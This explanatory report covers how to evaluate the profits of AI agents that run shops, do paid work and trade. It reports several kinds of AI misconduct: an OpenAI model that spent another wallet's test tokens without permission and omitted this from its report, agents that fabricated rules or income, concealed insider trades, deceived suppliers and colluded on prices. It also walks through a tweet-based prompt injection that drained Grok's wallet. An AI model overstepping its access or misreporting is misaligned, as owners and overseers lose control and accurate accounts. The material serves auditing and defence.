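The leaderboard reports five runs per model and the newer post reports six. With so few runs, it matters a lot what the margins mean. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5 is only 1.8 standard errors if the margins are standard errors, but about four if they are standard deviations of single runs. The two older Claude models are tied under either reading. Andon Labs also notes that a Grok model has beaten the newest Claude Opus for the first time, but with margins this wide, the $1,302 gap could easily be chance.

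GPT-6 Astra multiplied its money by 31, but this isn't comparable to a trader's return, because a vending machine's profit is limited by how much its customers buy, and extra capital soon stops helping. A better comparison is Andon Labs' estimate, quoted by Epoch AI, that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000. GPT-6 Astra made roughly a quarter of that. The $63,000 is a calculated figure, not the average result of people who tried.

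In the Arena, a competitive version, several agents run machines at the same location. GPT-6 Sol won three of four games and averaged $10,530, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at $8,094 and Grok 4.7 at $7,930. If the three models were equally good, one of them would win at least three of four games a third of the time, so GPT-6 Sol's solo score is stronger evidence that it is better than the other two. According to Andon Labs, all three models earned less than they did alone and deceived suppliers.

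Reports sometimes confuse the test's solo and competitive versions. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) presents Claude Opus 5's $11,182 as a competitive result, but the leaderboard lists it as a solo score.

### A model that had read about the test

Details of a simulated shop can leak into training data, just as old prices can. In November 2026, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* relayed a post by Andon Labs about Claude Fable 5.2, which had recognised the benchmark. The model recalled from the paper that every product had a price elasticity (how strongly sales react to price), a reference price and a base level of sales. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question. It was partly right, because the benchmark's description mentions suppliers who cheat or go bust.

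Knowing how a simulator computes demand could give an agent a large advantage that it wouldn't have in a live market. Yet Claude Fable 5.2 finished only twelfth. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. Suspicion may have made it too cautious, or it may be worse at this task. A tester could distinguish between these explanations by changing the demand formula and the description of the shop, then running the model again.

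Other groups have built simulated supermarkets and online stores, including one benchmark in which up to four stores share a warehouse. *AutoVend* (2026), which tests agents on vending operations at several sites, notes that it is hard to tell from final outcomes alone why an agent succeeds or fails. Two agents may both finish with $9,000, one because it overpaid suppliers and the other because it left the machine empty for weeks. The tester can distinguish these cases by logging the price paid per item and the days without stock.

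### Project Vend

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, searched the web for products and dealt with customers on Slack. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and also played the wholesaler, without making this apparent to the agent. The customers and products were real, but the agent's email contact with wholesalers was partly staged.

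The shop lost money. Its steepest loss came when Claudius bought metal cubes, which had become a joke among the staff, and sold them for less than it had paid. Claudius also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes but brought them back within days. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

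The longest breakdown began on 31 March 2025, when Claudius described a conversation with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where no Sarah worked. The next morning it claimed that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Claudius then wrote notes about a meeting, which never happened, where Anthropic's security team explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. After that it returned to normal. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or why it ended. Because an agent's own record of events can be false, testers need to check it against a source outside the agent.

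Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a December report on the second phase, describes a much better business than in the first. In this phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and had machines in San Francisco, New York and London. It could see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering. A human had to check its purchases before it could make them. A second agent, Clothius, designed and sold custom merchandise, and a third, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive.

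Weeks with a negative margin largely disappeared. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to procedures, especially a prompt that made Claudius research prices and delivery times before answering a customer. It gives less credit to Seymour Cash, the chief executive agent. Discounts fell by about 80% after Seymour Cash arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour Cash refused over a hundred of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved almost 90% of them. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses.

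Seymour Cash's bookkeeping was also unreliable. In a message that Anthropic published, it gave a revenue target of $15,000, current revenue of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, which should have been $12,350.80. The error is small, but it is another reason to take a shop's results from bank and sales records rather than the agent's summary.

It's hard to tell which change made the shop better, because the model, prompt, tools and staff of agents all changed, some of them gradually. Andon Labs also bought a laser etching machine, which made the metal cubes easier to sell at a profit. The customers, who were Anthropic's employees, grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals. Anthropic had two vending machines in San Francisco and could have kept the old set-up on one for comparison, although the same customers would have used both.

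People also stepped in when the agents got into trouble. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Claudius tried to hire a customer as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It also announced that an employee had been elected chief executive, and the project's overseers had to take the post back. Because of these interventions, the later profits reflect the work of both the agents and their overseers.

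Wall Street Journal reporters then tried both set-ups in their newsroom. Futurism reports that the agent began with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish before going broke. Because the reporters deliberately talked the agent into giving away its stock, the test is good evidence about determined attackers but rather poor evidence about what a machine would earn in an ordinary office.

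### Andon Market and other real businesses

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop on a San Francisco street. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and two human employees to manage. The lease totals $270,000, so Luna's budget couldn't cover it without profits or more funding.

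Luna chose the stock, hired the staff and found painters through Yelp. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times story, describes a store with empty front windows, no price tags and many candles. Customers paid by picking up a corded phone and telling Luna what they were buying, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. One customer got a free sweatshirt by offering to make a YouTube video, but Luna refused a reporter who made the same offer for a candle.

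Andon Labs formally employs the two workers and guarantees their wages. If Luna cancels a shift, people at the company handle the pay, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays a Bloomberg report. This arrangement protects the workers, but it also means Luna doesn't deal with all the consequences of a bad staffing decision. In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had forgotten its own attendance policy and someone had to remind it first.

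The shop had lost about $13,000 by the time of the Bloomberg report. Luna calculated that it needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. Rent takes about $250 of that, leaving about $250 for wages, stock and other expenses. This might be enough if the $500 is profit on the goods, but it is far too little if the $500 is sales.

Luna also predicted a profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely, KTVU reported in *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Five months after the opening, SFGATE found no customers in the shop, which was losing money fast, according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

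Andon Labs' café in Stockholm shows how much a shop run by an AI agent can depend on its staff to notice mistakes. *5th May 2026* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of Mona, the agent in charge. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven. The staff warned that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

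In Andon Labs' newest test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents think up their own businesses instead of running a ready-made shop, and compete to make the most profit from real customers. Eight of the businesses on its page, including a funeral-programme printer and a translation service, had 11 sales between them and a combined loss of $1,142. These figures are a snapshot of young businesses, and many human start-ups would look no better. Agents in this test also have to get strangers to notice their businesses, whereas the simulated vending machine's customers are generated by a formula.

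### A simulated shop and a real one

| | Vending-Bench 2 | Project Vend | Andon Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Simulated, with demand set by the software | Mostly Anthropic employees, many trying to trick the agent | The public, including curious visitors and reporters |
| Suppliers | Simulated; some cheat or go bankrupt | Andon Labs acted as wholesaler in phase one | Real businesses and contractors |
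| Repeat runs | Five or six per model | One continuing business that changed along the way | One shop |
| Help from people | None during a run | Restocking, purchase checks, rescues from bad deals | Two shop workers; lease, permits and personnel matters |
| Result | Up to $15,515 from $500 | Losses at first, then mostly profitable weeks | Losses |

Running five copies of Andon Market would cost $450,000 a year in rent alone, and each shop would have different neighbours. The simulation is therefore better for comparing two models or two prompts. It can't show whether an agent would make money in a real shop, because its designers decide how customers behave and are unlikely to anticipate everything that comes up in a real one, such as onion futures.

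Andon Labs staff stocked the first machine from the beginning, although Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes its premise as a business run "with no human input". Their work matters to the accounts as well as to the claim of autonomy. If a machine sells $400 of goods a week at a 25% margin, four hours of restocking at $25 an hour would wipe out its $100 profit. A tester should log the hours people spend on the shop and publish the profit with and without the cost of that labour.

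### Paid work priced in dollars

Some tests give an agent jobs that clients once paid people to do. The best-known early one is SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI released in February 2025. It used more than 1,400 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, for which clients had paid $1 million in total. A model was credited with the price of each job it completed, and the best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was credited with about $400,000. In many of the tasks, the model picked the best of several proposals for a job instead of writing code, and was credited with the job's full price if it chose correctly.

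The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. It contains 240 freelance projects worth $144,000, collected from 358 verified freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that the projects took people over 6,000 hours. An agent has to complete each project from beginning to end, and human evaluators compare the result with what a paid professional delivered. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the main score, the automation rate, as the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

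Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the best automation rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, or from about 6 acceptable projects out of 240 to about 39. The later figure has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, so chance can't explain the rise.

An agent with a rate of 16.1% may have done more or less than 16.1% of the work by value. The average project is worth $600 but the median is only $200, according to Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, so a few expensive projects make up much of the total. An agent that completed 39 projects at $200 each would have covered $7,800, or about 5% of the value.

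Even the value of the completed projects isn't income. The test doesn't require the agent to find a client, win the job against other bidders or work out what a vague brief means. The agent also loses no money when a project fails, whereas a freelancer who delivered unusable work five times out of six would have to refund those clients and would soon stop getting new ones.

Suppose someone uses an agent with a 16% success rate to take on 100 jobs at $200 each. The 16 good results bring in $3,200. Nobody knows in advance which 16 they will be, so a person has to check all 100 before delivery. Each check takes half an hour at $50 an hour, so checking costs $2,500. If running the model costs another $10 per job, or $1,000, the business loses $300. At a success rate of 30%, it would make a profit of $2,500. But prices wouldn't stay at $200 for long if many people could run the same agent, because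 clients could run it too.

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks. They expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that AI can take over whole professions. The projects test whether an agent can do work that somebody has already specified, and in many jobs specifying the work is a large part of the job.

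### Agents that bargain for people

Agents can also trade with each other on people's behalf. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic ran a one-week marketplace, similar to the classified-ads site Craigslist, for employees in its San Francisco office. Claude agents represented both buyers and sellers. Anthropic wanted to know whether agents could make deals that people would be happy with, and whether stronger models would get better terms.

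VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that the agents of 69 employees handled over 500 items and closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000, or about $22 each. Agents that ran on Opus, the stronger of two Claude models, sold items for $2.68 more on average than those on the smaller Haiku, and bought them for $2.45 less. They also completed about two more deals each. Participants didn't clearly notice when a weaker model had put them at a disadvantage, so customer satisfaction surveys may not reveal a bad agent.

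Those price differences are sizeable next to a $22 deal, but unlike the extra deals, they don't create value. If a seller would accept $15 for a lamp and a buyer would pay up to $30, any deal between them creates $15 of value, and the price only decides how they split it. When a stronger seller's agent raises the price by $2.68, that money comes from the buyer. When it closes a deal that a weaker agent would have missed, both people can gain.

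A score based on prices alone would therefore reward an agent for winning money from the other side, as in a prediction market. In a fairer test, the tester asks each user, before bargaining starts, for the lowest price they would accept or the highest they would pay. The tester can then work out how much value the deals created and how much of it each agent secured for its user. The agents need to keep those limits private, because a buyer's agent that reveals its $30 limit will probably end up paying close to $30.

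## Checking how the money was made

An agent's balance doesn't show whether it earned the money by permitted means. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares the problem to stock trading, where people can often earn more by breaking the law than by following it. A trader who breaks the law and hides the evidence well looks just as law-abiding as an honest trader and more effective. Testers who rank agents by profit alone will reward any agent that cheats without getting caught.

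A tester can audit how the agent made its money in four steps: rebuild the account from exchange or blockchain records, trace the money to its sources, compare the agent's report with the records, and read the decisions behind the largest gains. The agent's explanations come late because a tester who starts with them may check only the transactions the agent mentioned.

### Fees paid from someone else's wallet

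On 26 June 2026, an internal OpenAI research model was updating a crypto trading app. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* quotes part of the assignment, which was to replace placeholder addresses with working smart contracts on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. Putting a contract on Sepolia requires a network fee in test tokens. OpenAI had given the model no funded wallet and no permission to spend from any wallet it might find, according to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026).

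The model tried to get free test tokens and failed, so it paid the fees from a funded wallet that wasn't its own. According to The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent*, its reasoning log includes the question of whether this was ethical and the conclusion that the funds were effectively abandoned and the tokens had no value. The model then completed the task and left the spending out of its final report.

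OpenAI discovered the incident on 25 September, 13 weeks after it happened, during an audit of earlier runs. It reported the case on its public misalignment tracker, which lists 19 incidents (Grigera Naón, 2026, *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*). The word "robbed" in the title makes the loss sound larger than it was, since the tokens had little real-world value. OpenAI was more concerned that the model had relied on its own estimate of the harm instead of getting the owner's consent. A single case with nearly worthless tokens can't show how often a model would do this with real money.

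CoinGape's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Reveals Its AI Agent Stole Funds* reports that the contracts worked, 12 unit tests passed and the app built successfully, so the run would have passed under a score that measured only success. Subtracting the agent's costs would have made the run look even better, because the agent paid no network fees. An agent that stopped and asked for tokens would have failed under the same success-only score unless somebody answered.

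Cheating turns up in other evaluations too. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list from an evaluator of AI models, mentions more than 100 solutions that the evaluator judged to be cheating. The evaluator thinks there were probably more attempts that didn't succeed.

### Rebuilding the account

The tester downloads every fill, fee and transfer from the exchange, or every transaction from the blockchain, and checks that they add up:

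closing balance = opening balance + deposits − withdrawals + trading profit − fees ± funding.

These records should come straight from the exchange, because the harness may have its own errors.

Suppose an account starts with $10,000 and ends with $11,900. The fills show a trading profit of $1,150, fees of $230 and funding payments of $20, which gives a balance of $10,900. The remaining $1,000 didn't come from trading. If the transfer records show that the tester topped up the account in the second week, the agent's return was 9% instead of 19%. If they show a deposit from an unknown address, the tester needs to investigate where the money came from.

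To trace inflows, the tester needs a list of permitted sources, written before the trial. For a trading agent, the list might include the starting capital, sale proceeds, settlement payouts and funding. A referral bonus or a transfer from another agent's account may be harmless, but it isn't trading profit. For a shop, the list would include customer payments but not a loan from an employee.

Tracing inflows alone would have missed the OpenAI case. According to The Paypers, the network charged the fees directly to the wallet the model had used, so no tokens moved to another wallet. A tester therefore also has to list the costs the work must have incurred and find out who paid each one. Deploying a contract on Sepolia requires a fee, so if the contract works and none of the agent's accounts shows the fee, somebody else paid it.

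An audit is much easier if the harness links the records as it creates them. For every decision in DX Terminal Pro, the memecoin event with real ether, Barton and colleagues kept linked records of the user's settings, the exact prompt, the model's reasoning, the order, the result of the harness's checks and the outcome on the blockchain. Without these links, an auditor looking at the totals couldn't tell whether a trade was missed because the model was confused, the instructions were contradictory or the harness rightly rejected the order.

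### False statements by trading agents

The next step is to compare the agent's report with the rebuilt account. The DX Research Group found several kinds of false statement in its own agents' output. For example, some DXAP agents claimed funding income that the platform's simulator never paid. Barton and colleagues don't say how often this happened. A tester who added up profits from those agents' messages would have included this false income.

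In tests before the launch, agents in DX Terminal Pro also cited made-up rules, with names like "Hierarchy rule #2", in 57% of their decisions to sell. The group removed law-like wording from the prompt, told the agents that earlier decisions were context rather than precedent, and banned invented thresholds and named rules. The rate fell to 3%.

Over three weeks of the live event, a broader measure of fabrication fell from 13.3% to 6.1% of trades but stayed between 41% and 54% of decisions to wait. The prompt and the model didn't change, so the fall must have another cause. The market may have changed, or the agents that fabricated most may have traded less. Agents waited far more often than they traded, so a tester who audits only trades would miss most of the false statements.

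The 57% and 13.3% figures measure different things, so they can't show whether the problem got better or worse after the launch. The rates also cover every kind of fabrication the group counted, and an agent can invent a reason for a trade but still report the profit correctly.

Even so, an agent's own profit figure is not evidence of profit, because a model can produce a plausible number without calculating it or taking it from a record. The Paypers describes another OpenAI case, in which a model couldn't retrieve some figures and made them up. A trading agent could do the same if its balance query fails.

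The harness can also mislead the agent. In one of the DX group's model comparisons, 14.9% of tool calls failed even though the connection reported success. An agent that sees "success" may report a purchase that never happened, so Barton and colleagues accept results only from reconstructed fills, not from an agent's text.

Training can make models more honest, but it doesn't remove the need to check. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, measured "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. After training on anti-scheming rules, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI cautions that the models may have behaved better partly because they recognised that they were being tested. Even at a rate of 0.4%, an agent that writes thousands of reports over months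 of trading would produce four false or incomplete ones per thousand.

### Reading the decisions behind the largest gains

Nobody can read every decision in a long trial, so the tester should review the most profitable positions first. In Alpha Arena, one bitcoin trade added 18% to Claude Sonnet 4.5's account. For each large gain, the tester checks what the agent had read before it placed the order, whether that information was public, whom the agent had contacted and what reason it recorded. The tester should then check a random sample of the other decisions, because an agent can also break rules to avoid a loss.

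The tester should read the whole record of each decision. The DX group once had a bug that kept only the last message of five-message turns. In the OpenAI case, the final report looked clean, but the evidence was in the earlier reasoning and transaction.

Asking the agent afterwards is much less useful, because it may make up a reason on the spot. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) told two language models to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". When he later asked what they had chosen, their answers were spread across the ten options, although every run had been identical up to that point. The answers couldn't have reported an earlier choice, because no run contained one. When the conversation did contain a secret choice, the models assigned it about 99.9% of the answer probability.

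The reasons an agent records at the time of a trade can be wrong too. In MEMEbench, the DX group rebuilt trading situations and swapped the names of the tokens, using 383 names in 18,560 model calls. Models picked tokens with animal names more often than others, even when their explanations cited market data. If a tester suspects that something improper, such as a private message, influenced a trade, replaying the situation several times with and without it gives better evidence than the agent's explanation.

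### Trading on inside information

Insider trading can leave an ordinary-looking ledger. The agent buys a stock with its own money, a merger follows, and the price rises. The private tip appears only in the agent's inputs, so the harness has to save everything the agent reads.

In 2023, Apollo Research tested GPT-4, then a leading model, as an AI investment manager under pressure to perform at a simulated trading firm. GPT-4 received a tip about an unannounced merger and later had to report its trade to a manager. It traded on the tip and then avoided disclosing it, though the prompt hadn't told it to lie. How often it made the trade depended heavily on whether its instructions permitted or discouraged trading on such tips.

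In September 2026, Shkolnikov recreated the scenario with two newer open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The fictional agent had already made the trade, so his experiments measured concealment rather than willingness to trade on a tip. The main question was whether the agent had received non-public information before the announcement. He could see the probability the models gave to each answer, so he didn't have to rely on the one they happened to produce.

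Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher when Amy didn't already know about it than when she did, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. These differences were 59 and 25 points with positively framed questions, but only 8 points and 1 point with negatively framed ones. A tester should therefore word questions about rule-breaking in several ways, and should record whether the prompt mentions that someone will check the ledger.

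He then compared two prompts. Both gave the agent a motive to hide the source: compliance would reverse the trade if the report named a non-public source. The second prompt also told the agent how to hide the source, which raised the preference for concealment by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. When the models could reason first, the differences were about 36 points for Gemma and 29 for Qwen.

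These results support the main objection to the 2023 simulation, that the prompt produced much of the behaviour. Shkolnikov argues that the simulation doesn't establish that GPT-4 had a deceptive goal of its own, and compares the model to a person reading out a misleading script that somebody else wrote. Random sampling can also lead a model to give a false answer even when it assigns the true one a higher probability.

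The objection is convincing about the model's goals, but it matters less to someone running a trading test. Trading prompts also assign a role and tell the agent to make money, and a profit from a forbidden tip is invalid regardless of why the agent used it. The simulation is much weaker evidence about how often agents would use forbidden tips in practice, because the researchers supplied the tip, the pressure and the opportunity.

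### Agreeing on prices

Agents that run competing shops can raise their profits by agreeing on prices. Suppose two agents each run a vending machine, buy cans for $1 and sell them for $1.50. Together they sell 100 cans a week, split evenly, so each makes $25. If they agree to charge $2.50 and total sales fall to 60 cans, each makes $45. Both balances grow 80% faster, although neither agent has become better at running its shop.

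*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) tested price collusion in a simulated market with five buyers and five sellers, all of them language models. In a double auction, sellers post the prices they want and buyers post the prices they'll pay. Each agent could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. Sellers colluded significantly more when they could send each other messages in plain language. Using a mix of models instead of a single one didn't always reduce collusion.

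The researchers compared markets where sellers could talk with ones where they couldn't, so the experiment shows that a communication channel makes a difference, even if providing one invited collusion. It doesn't show how agents would behave in a market with hundreds of sellers, or in one where new sellers arrive whenever prices rise.

High prices alone are weak evidence of an agreement. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) notes that some researchers infer collusion when prices stay above the competitive level and sellers undercut each other by only a cent. It tested three groups of models from two providers and concludes that they are at best partly aligned with the double auction. Prices may therefore stay high because the models trade badly. A one-cent cut can also be ordinary competition, since it gives up the least revenue while still making the seller's price the lowest.

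Messages between the agents are better evidence. A tester who runs several shops should save every message, then run the same shops again with the agents unable to communicate. If prices fall, the messages probably helped keep them high.

### Collusion without an agreement

Trading algorithms can earn collusive profits without exchanging messages. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated speculators that have private information about an asset and trade it repeatedly. The speculators were simple programs, not language models, and used reinforcement learning to find out by trial and error which actions earn the most.

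When an informed speculator buys heavily, the price rises towards the asset's true value and the profit per share shrinks. If all the speculators hold back, the price reflects less of what they know and each can earn more. Any one of them could gain in the short term by trading more heavily, but the simulated speculators learned to hold back and kept their profits above the competitive level.

Dou and colleagues identify two mechanisms. In the first, a speculator watches the price for signs that a rival has traded too aggressively, then punishes the rival by trading aggressively too. An earlier version of the paper, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), finds this behavior when many investors trade without regard to information and there is little random trading. Less random trading makes a rival's aggressive trades easier to spot in the price.

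The second mechanism is a shared flaw in learning. An algorithm may try an aggressive strategy, lose money through bad luck, and drop the strategy for good. If all the algorithms do this, only cautious strategies remain. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) calls this "artificial stupidity" and notes that, unlike the punishment mechanism, it persists even in efficient markets.

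Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion". He argues that collusion requires a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper's abstract rules out agreement, communication and intent. His objection is stronger for the second mechanism, where each algorithm fails to learn a better strategy, than for the first, where a threat of punishment has the same effect as an agreement.

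*Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026), a study of algorithms that carry out large trades, argues that profits above the competitive level look collusive when the algorithms have also learned to punish deviations. A tester can check for this in a simulation by forcing one agent to trade harder for a single round and watching the others. If they retaliate enough that deviating isn't worthwhile, the high profits probably depend on the threat of punishment. If they don't react, a shared learning flaw is more likely, though other market participants lose out in both cases.

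These simulations are limited evidence about live markets. The designers chose the number of traders, the learning method and the rules, and the same traders met repeatedly. If traders in a live market held back from trading on their information, a newcomer could trade on it and take their profits.

Language-model agents can also act alike without any strategy towards each other. The DX Terminal Pro agents that bought the same token within an hour couldn't communicate, but they shared a model and saw the same market data. Identical trades are therefore a reason to read the agents' messages and reasoning, but they don't prove collusion.

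### Which breaches void a run

A sensible default is to void a run if the agent used money, accounts or information without permission, fixed prices with a rival, or tampered with the records behind the score. The amount shouldn't matter. Under a rule that ignored breaches worth less than a dollar, the OpenAI run would have passed, even though the agent relied on its own estimate of the harm instead of the owner's permission. Evaluators can report other breaches beside the score.

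| Breach | Treatment | What the treatment hides |
|---|---|---|
| The agent spends money or uses an account without permission | Void | How well it did the rest of the work |
| It trades on information that the rules forbid | Void | Whether it would have profited anyway |
| It agrees on prices with a rival | Void for every agent in the agreement | Which agent proposed it |
| It changes the harness or the records | Void | How easy the tester made it |
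| It breaks a position limit | Report, with profit recalculated without the excess positions | The effect of those positions on later trades |
| It makes false statements that don't change the balance | Report the rate | The harm to an owner who relies on them |
| Prices stay high with no sign of an agreement or a threat | Report | A possible cost to customers |

How evaluators treat an agent's false statements should depend on what they claim about the agent. If they claim only that it forecasts well, they can keep the score and report any invented reason for a trade alongside it. But a false report about money should void the run when they claim that people can leave the agent unattended, because that report may be all the owner sees.

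Void runs also have to stay in the count. Suppose an agent earns 5% in each of eight runs. In two others, it loses 30%, breaks a rule to try to recover the money, and still ends down 30%. If the tester drops the two void runs, the agent's average return is +5%. Over all ten runs, it is −2%. The tester should publish the number of void runs next to the average, along with the balance in each void run and the rule the agent broke.

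## Letting an agent hold funds and credentials unattended

An agent that breaks a rule spoils its own result, but when it holds money unattended, other people and the software around it can spoil the result too. Custody (who can move the money, and how) is therefore a measurement problem as well as the security problem people usually discuss. A final balance measures the agent's performance only if the agent's own decisions produced it.

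Letting an agent hold funds and credentials unattended can go wrong in four ways. Outsiders may take the funds or steer the agent's orders. People may help the agent without recording it. Part of the agent's score may be due to safeguards rather than the agent itself. Or the agent may reach resources outside the test, like the OpenAI research model that paid its fees from somebody else's wallet.

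### The transfer from Grok's wallet

On 4 May 2026, a crypto service called Bankr moved 3 billion DRB tokens from a wallet tied to Grok, the chatbot on X, to a stranger. Bankr's bot carries out transfers and trades that people request in plain language. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* values the tokens at $155,000 to $200,000. An outsider posted a message that led Grok to publish what looked like a payment instruction, and Bankr's bot carried it out. This was prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that a model will read, rather than the theft of a private key. CryptoSlate pieced the sequence together from public posts because the original message was no longer online.

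The wallet's ownership isn't obvious. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes Bankr as saying it doesn't hold the keys, but also reports that Bankr signed and broadcast the transfer. The signature matters more to a tester, because software that can get a transfer signed can spend the money, whoever formally holds the key.

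A Bankr developer said that 80% of the money had been returned, while AMBCrypto gives a range of 80% to 88% and mentions public pressure. A score based on the balance after the refund would show a loss of only 12% to 20% of the transfer, although the controls had failed for all of it. Because the refund depended on the person who took the tokens, a tester should score the loss before any recovery and report the recovery separately.

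The loss could count against the model, the harness or the operator, meaning the person or company that funds the agent and sets its limits. Grok turned a disguised message into clear text, which is ordinary work for a chatbot. Bankr's software then treated that public text as an order. According to the developer, an earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored replies from Grok to prevent this, but the latest rewrite left out the block. The earlier version would have ignored the same reply, so most of the loss counts against the harness.

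An operator could also have prevented it using Bankr's controls, which include restricted API keys, lists of permitted recipients and a switch that turns off commands from X replies. But since the wallet was created automatically, it isn't clear that anyone was acting as its operator.

### The breach of 14 Bankr wallets

On 19 May, Bankr announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 wallets. The Merkle puts the losses at $170,000 or more. That is close to the value of the tokens taken from Grok's wallet two weeks earlier, and press accounts have treated the two as one event.

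The Merkle attributes the second breach to the method reported for the first. Its source is Yu Xian, a co-founder of the security firm SlowMist, who was quoting a reply from Bankr's bot account. According to the reply, the breach resulted from an interaction between Grok and the bot. If the bot wrote that reply itself, it is weak evidence, because a model can easily repeat a familiar explanation of an earlier incident. The cause of the second breach is therefore best treated as unknown.

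The two accounts also differ on whose wallets these were. The Merkle calls them internal wallets, while Yu wrote that they belonged to users. Bankr promised to reimburse all lost funds, so the service's operator, rather than the wallets' owners, should end up with the loss.

When nobody knows the cause, a tester can't fairly blame the model for the loss. The loss still counts against the whole system, which was in charge of the money when it left the wallets. The 14 wallets also count as only one security incident because they shared one service, so they give a tester only one observation of that service's security.

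### Owockibot's leaked key

In a third, much smaller incident in February 2026, a key belonging to an AI agent called Owockibot leaked, with losses of about $2,100. The size of such a loss depends mostly on how much the wallet holds and how soon someone notices, so it is a poor guide to how serious the mistake was.

Whether a leaked key counts against the model depends on how the key got out. If the model could read its own key and published it, the leak counts against the model, although the harness gave it access to a secret it didn't need. If a person put the key in a public file, the operator is responsible for the loss. The loss doesn't measure how well the agent trades in either case.

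*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, three American universities and elsewhere, supports keeping secrets away from the model. It analyses eleven real attacks on AI agents and finds that all of them let information flow where it shouldn't. In one, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but mistakenly omitted one that an attacker could use to extract API keys. The researchers chose the attacks as illustrations, so the sample doesn't show how common such leaks are.

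The paper mainly recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing every limit outside it. For a trading agent, this means the model submits an order request, and a separate program that the model can't read or change holds the key and signs the order.

### Help that nobody records

Prediction Arena's operators didn't override trades, but people can help an agent in less visible ways. They may restart it after a crash, top up its balance, warn it about a suspicious message or remove a misleading note from its memory. They may also change the software. After the Grok transfer, Bankr added a stronger block on Grok's account, so later results would have come from a different harness.

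Customer approvals are easy to overlook because they are built into the product. Finder, a comparison site, says that agents customers build in Robinhood's own app ask for approval of trades by default. The results of an account run this way reflect the customer's decisions as well as the agent's.

Suppose an agent proposes 40 trades. Its owner approves 38, which earn $300 in total, and rejects two, which would have lost $250 each. The account shows a $300 profit, but it would have lost $200 without the owner. The harness should save each rejected order and the price at the time, so that the tester can estimate how the account would have done if the agent had traded unattended. The estimate is rough because the two losses would have left the agent less money for later trades.

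Even a run without any help needs to be long before it supports a claim about unattended operation. If an agent has the same small chance r of a serious incident each day, the chance of n days without one is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest r that fits a clean record reasonably well:

r ≈ 3/n.

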